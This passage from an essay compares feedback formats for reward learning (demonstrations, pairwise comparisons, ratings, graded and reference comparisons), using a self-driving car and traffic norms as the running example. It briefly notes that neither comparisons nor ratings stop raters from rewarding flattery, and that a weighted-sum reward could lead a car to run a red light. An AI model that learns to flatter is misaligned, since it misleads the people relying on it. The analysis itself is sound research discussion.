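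Adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in seven games. Demonstrations typically halved the labelling needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress because the judges never saw good play to prefer. But demonstrations made the agent worse at Enduro, where the human player wasn't very good.

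Some runs also used automatic comparisons, which paired demonstrations with the agent's early clips and always labelled the demonstration as better. For a car at the quiet junction, this would weaken the effect of people's judgements. A clone of the drivers stops 30% of the time, as they do, so in automatic comparisons between a full stop and a roll, each would win half the time. If 90% of raters prefer the full stop and there are two automatic comparisons for each human one, as in the first batch of Ibarz and colleagues' labels, the share of comparisons favouring the full stop would fall to 63%.

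DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward function, then asks for the comparisons that would be most informative. This saves questions when the demonstrators are good. When they aren't, the comparisons have to overturn the initial belief. If each clip of a rolled stop doubles the odds that drivers should roll, 20 clips raise the odds to about a million to one. If each comparison favouring a full stop divides the odds by three, it would take 13 comparisons to make stopping more likely to be right. With thousands of clips, no realistic number of comparisons could outweigh common behaviour, so a designer should limit how much the demonstrations count.

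MORAL, which Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues published in 2022, deals with norms more explicitly. It learns a separate reward function from each set of demonstrations, then uses comparisons to find how much weight each should have:

total reward = w₁ × (reward for norm 1) + w₂ × (reward for norm 2) + …

For example, one group of drivers might demonstrate obeying signs and another giving cyclists plenty of room. Comparisons between trips that satisfy only one of these norms would show how people trade them off. The number of drivers in each group doesn't set the weights, which is an advantage over pooling all the recordings. But a weighted sum always lets following one norm offset breaking another. The car may therefore run a red light if doing so allows enough courtesy, even if people think that no amount of courtesy would excuse it.

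In RLHF, chatbot developers have since adopted the same basic sequence as the Atari work, with written examples as the demonstrations. Combining more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged reward models from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than average in a walking task.

### The case for each format

Comparisons are most useful when every option is flawed. Suppose a driver mounts the kerb to avoid a child. A rater who sees only that clip might mark it down for leaving the road, but one who also sees the alternative will know it was the right choice. Comparisons also let raters make fine distinctions without agreeing on a scale. White and colleagues concede that their method may learn a less refined reward because it doesn't distinguish between clips with the same rating. They suggest using ratings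 to learn quickly at first and comparisons to refine the reward later.

A rating requires only one clip, and scoring 100 clips implies an order for up to 4,950 pairs. White and colleagues mainly argue that someone comparing two clips can't report that one is better but both are bad. An agent trained on such comparisons can improve steadily without any sign that its behaviour is still unacceptable.

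Neither format prevents raters from rewarding flattery.

### Formats in between

In a graded comparison, raters say how strongly they prefer one option. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a 2021 study by Wilde and colleagues, which found that graded comparisons worked better than plain ones. They help separate small differences from large ones, but a rater can strongly prefer rolling through a stop to driving through it at full speed without finding rolling acceptable.

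A designer can also collect scores and turn them into comparisons. In Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, a teacher scores whole runs from 0 to 10, and the method treats a larger gap as stronger evidence that one run is better. If two scores differ by d, the target probability that the higher-scored run is better is

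1 − 1 / [2(d + 2)²].

This gives a probability of 94.4% for a gap of 1 and 99.2% for a gap of 6. Liu and colleagues intend similar scores to give a probability close to 50%, but their settings give near certainty even for a one-point gap. Their interface also shows teachers similar runs they have already scored and lets them correct old scores, which should make the scores more consistent. In the main tests, a program did the scoring.

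Applying this method separately to each person's scores would solve the problem of the lenient and strict raters, because both rated full stops 4 points above rolled ones. But it would also discard information about which clips each rater considered acceptable.

Comparing every clip with the same barely acceptable one would keep that information. If the designer sets the reference clip's reward to zero, the probability of preferring clip A to it is σ(r_A). A clip that 88% of raters prefer gets a reward of 2, and one that only 12% prefer gets −2. A positive reward then means that most raters prefer the clip to the barely acceptable one. But choosing the reference is itself a judgement about what is acceptable. The reference also has to be similar enough to each clip to compare, since a barely acceptable stop is little help in judging how closely a car passed a cyclist.

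Pairwise comparisons could also let raters answer "both acceptable" or "both unacceptable". In the example with four clips, raters could reject both ways of driving through and accept both stops, which would rank the stops above the other two without a direct comparison. The Atari annotators could call two clips equal or say they couldn't compare them, but neither answer would distinguish two good clips from two bad ones. Ideally, a rater would still say which of two unacceptable clips was worse, because the car may sometimes have no acceptable option.

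None of the experiments described here trained an agent with a barely acceptable reference or a "both unacceptable" option. Either would be fairly cheap to test with human raters, and both address the gap that matters most for norms.

### Permissibility and rank

Norms often allow several acceptable choices. Suppose 55% of raters prefer waiting behind the cyclist to overtaking safely, while 90% accept each. A reward fitted to the comparisons scores waiting only 0.2 points higher, but a car that maximises this reward will wait every time. If the car also used the approval rates, it could overtake when the passenger was in a hurry. Comparisons alone don't show that both choices are acceptable, and the pairs in Waymo's VL-DPO had the same limitation.

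For a social norm, it therefore makes sense to ask about acceptability first. The answers can determine which actions the car may take, and comparisons can help it choose among them. When no action is acceptable, comparisons can identify the least bad one.

A yes/no question about acceptability is probably better for this than a score from 1 to 10. When one rater gives a rolled stop 6 and another gives it 1, they may disagree about driving or just use the scale differently. If one answers "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable", they more likely disagree about driving, though they could still understand the word differently. The share of people who answer "acceptable" is also easy to interpret, and it directly measures an injunctive norm. R4 lets the rating levels change during training, for example by merging several low levels as the agent improves. That is useful for teaching a robot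 to run, but the acceptability of a rolled stop shouldn't depend on how well the car has learned to drive.

Even if every rater answers clearly, the designer still has to decide whether a majority is enough. If 60% accept a rolled stop and 40% don't, the 40% may include most of the people who use the crossing.
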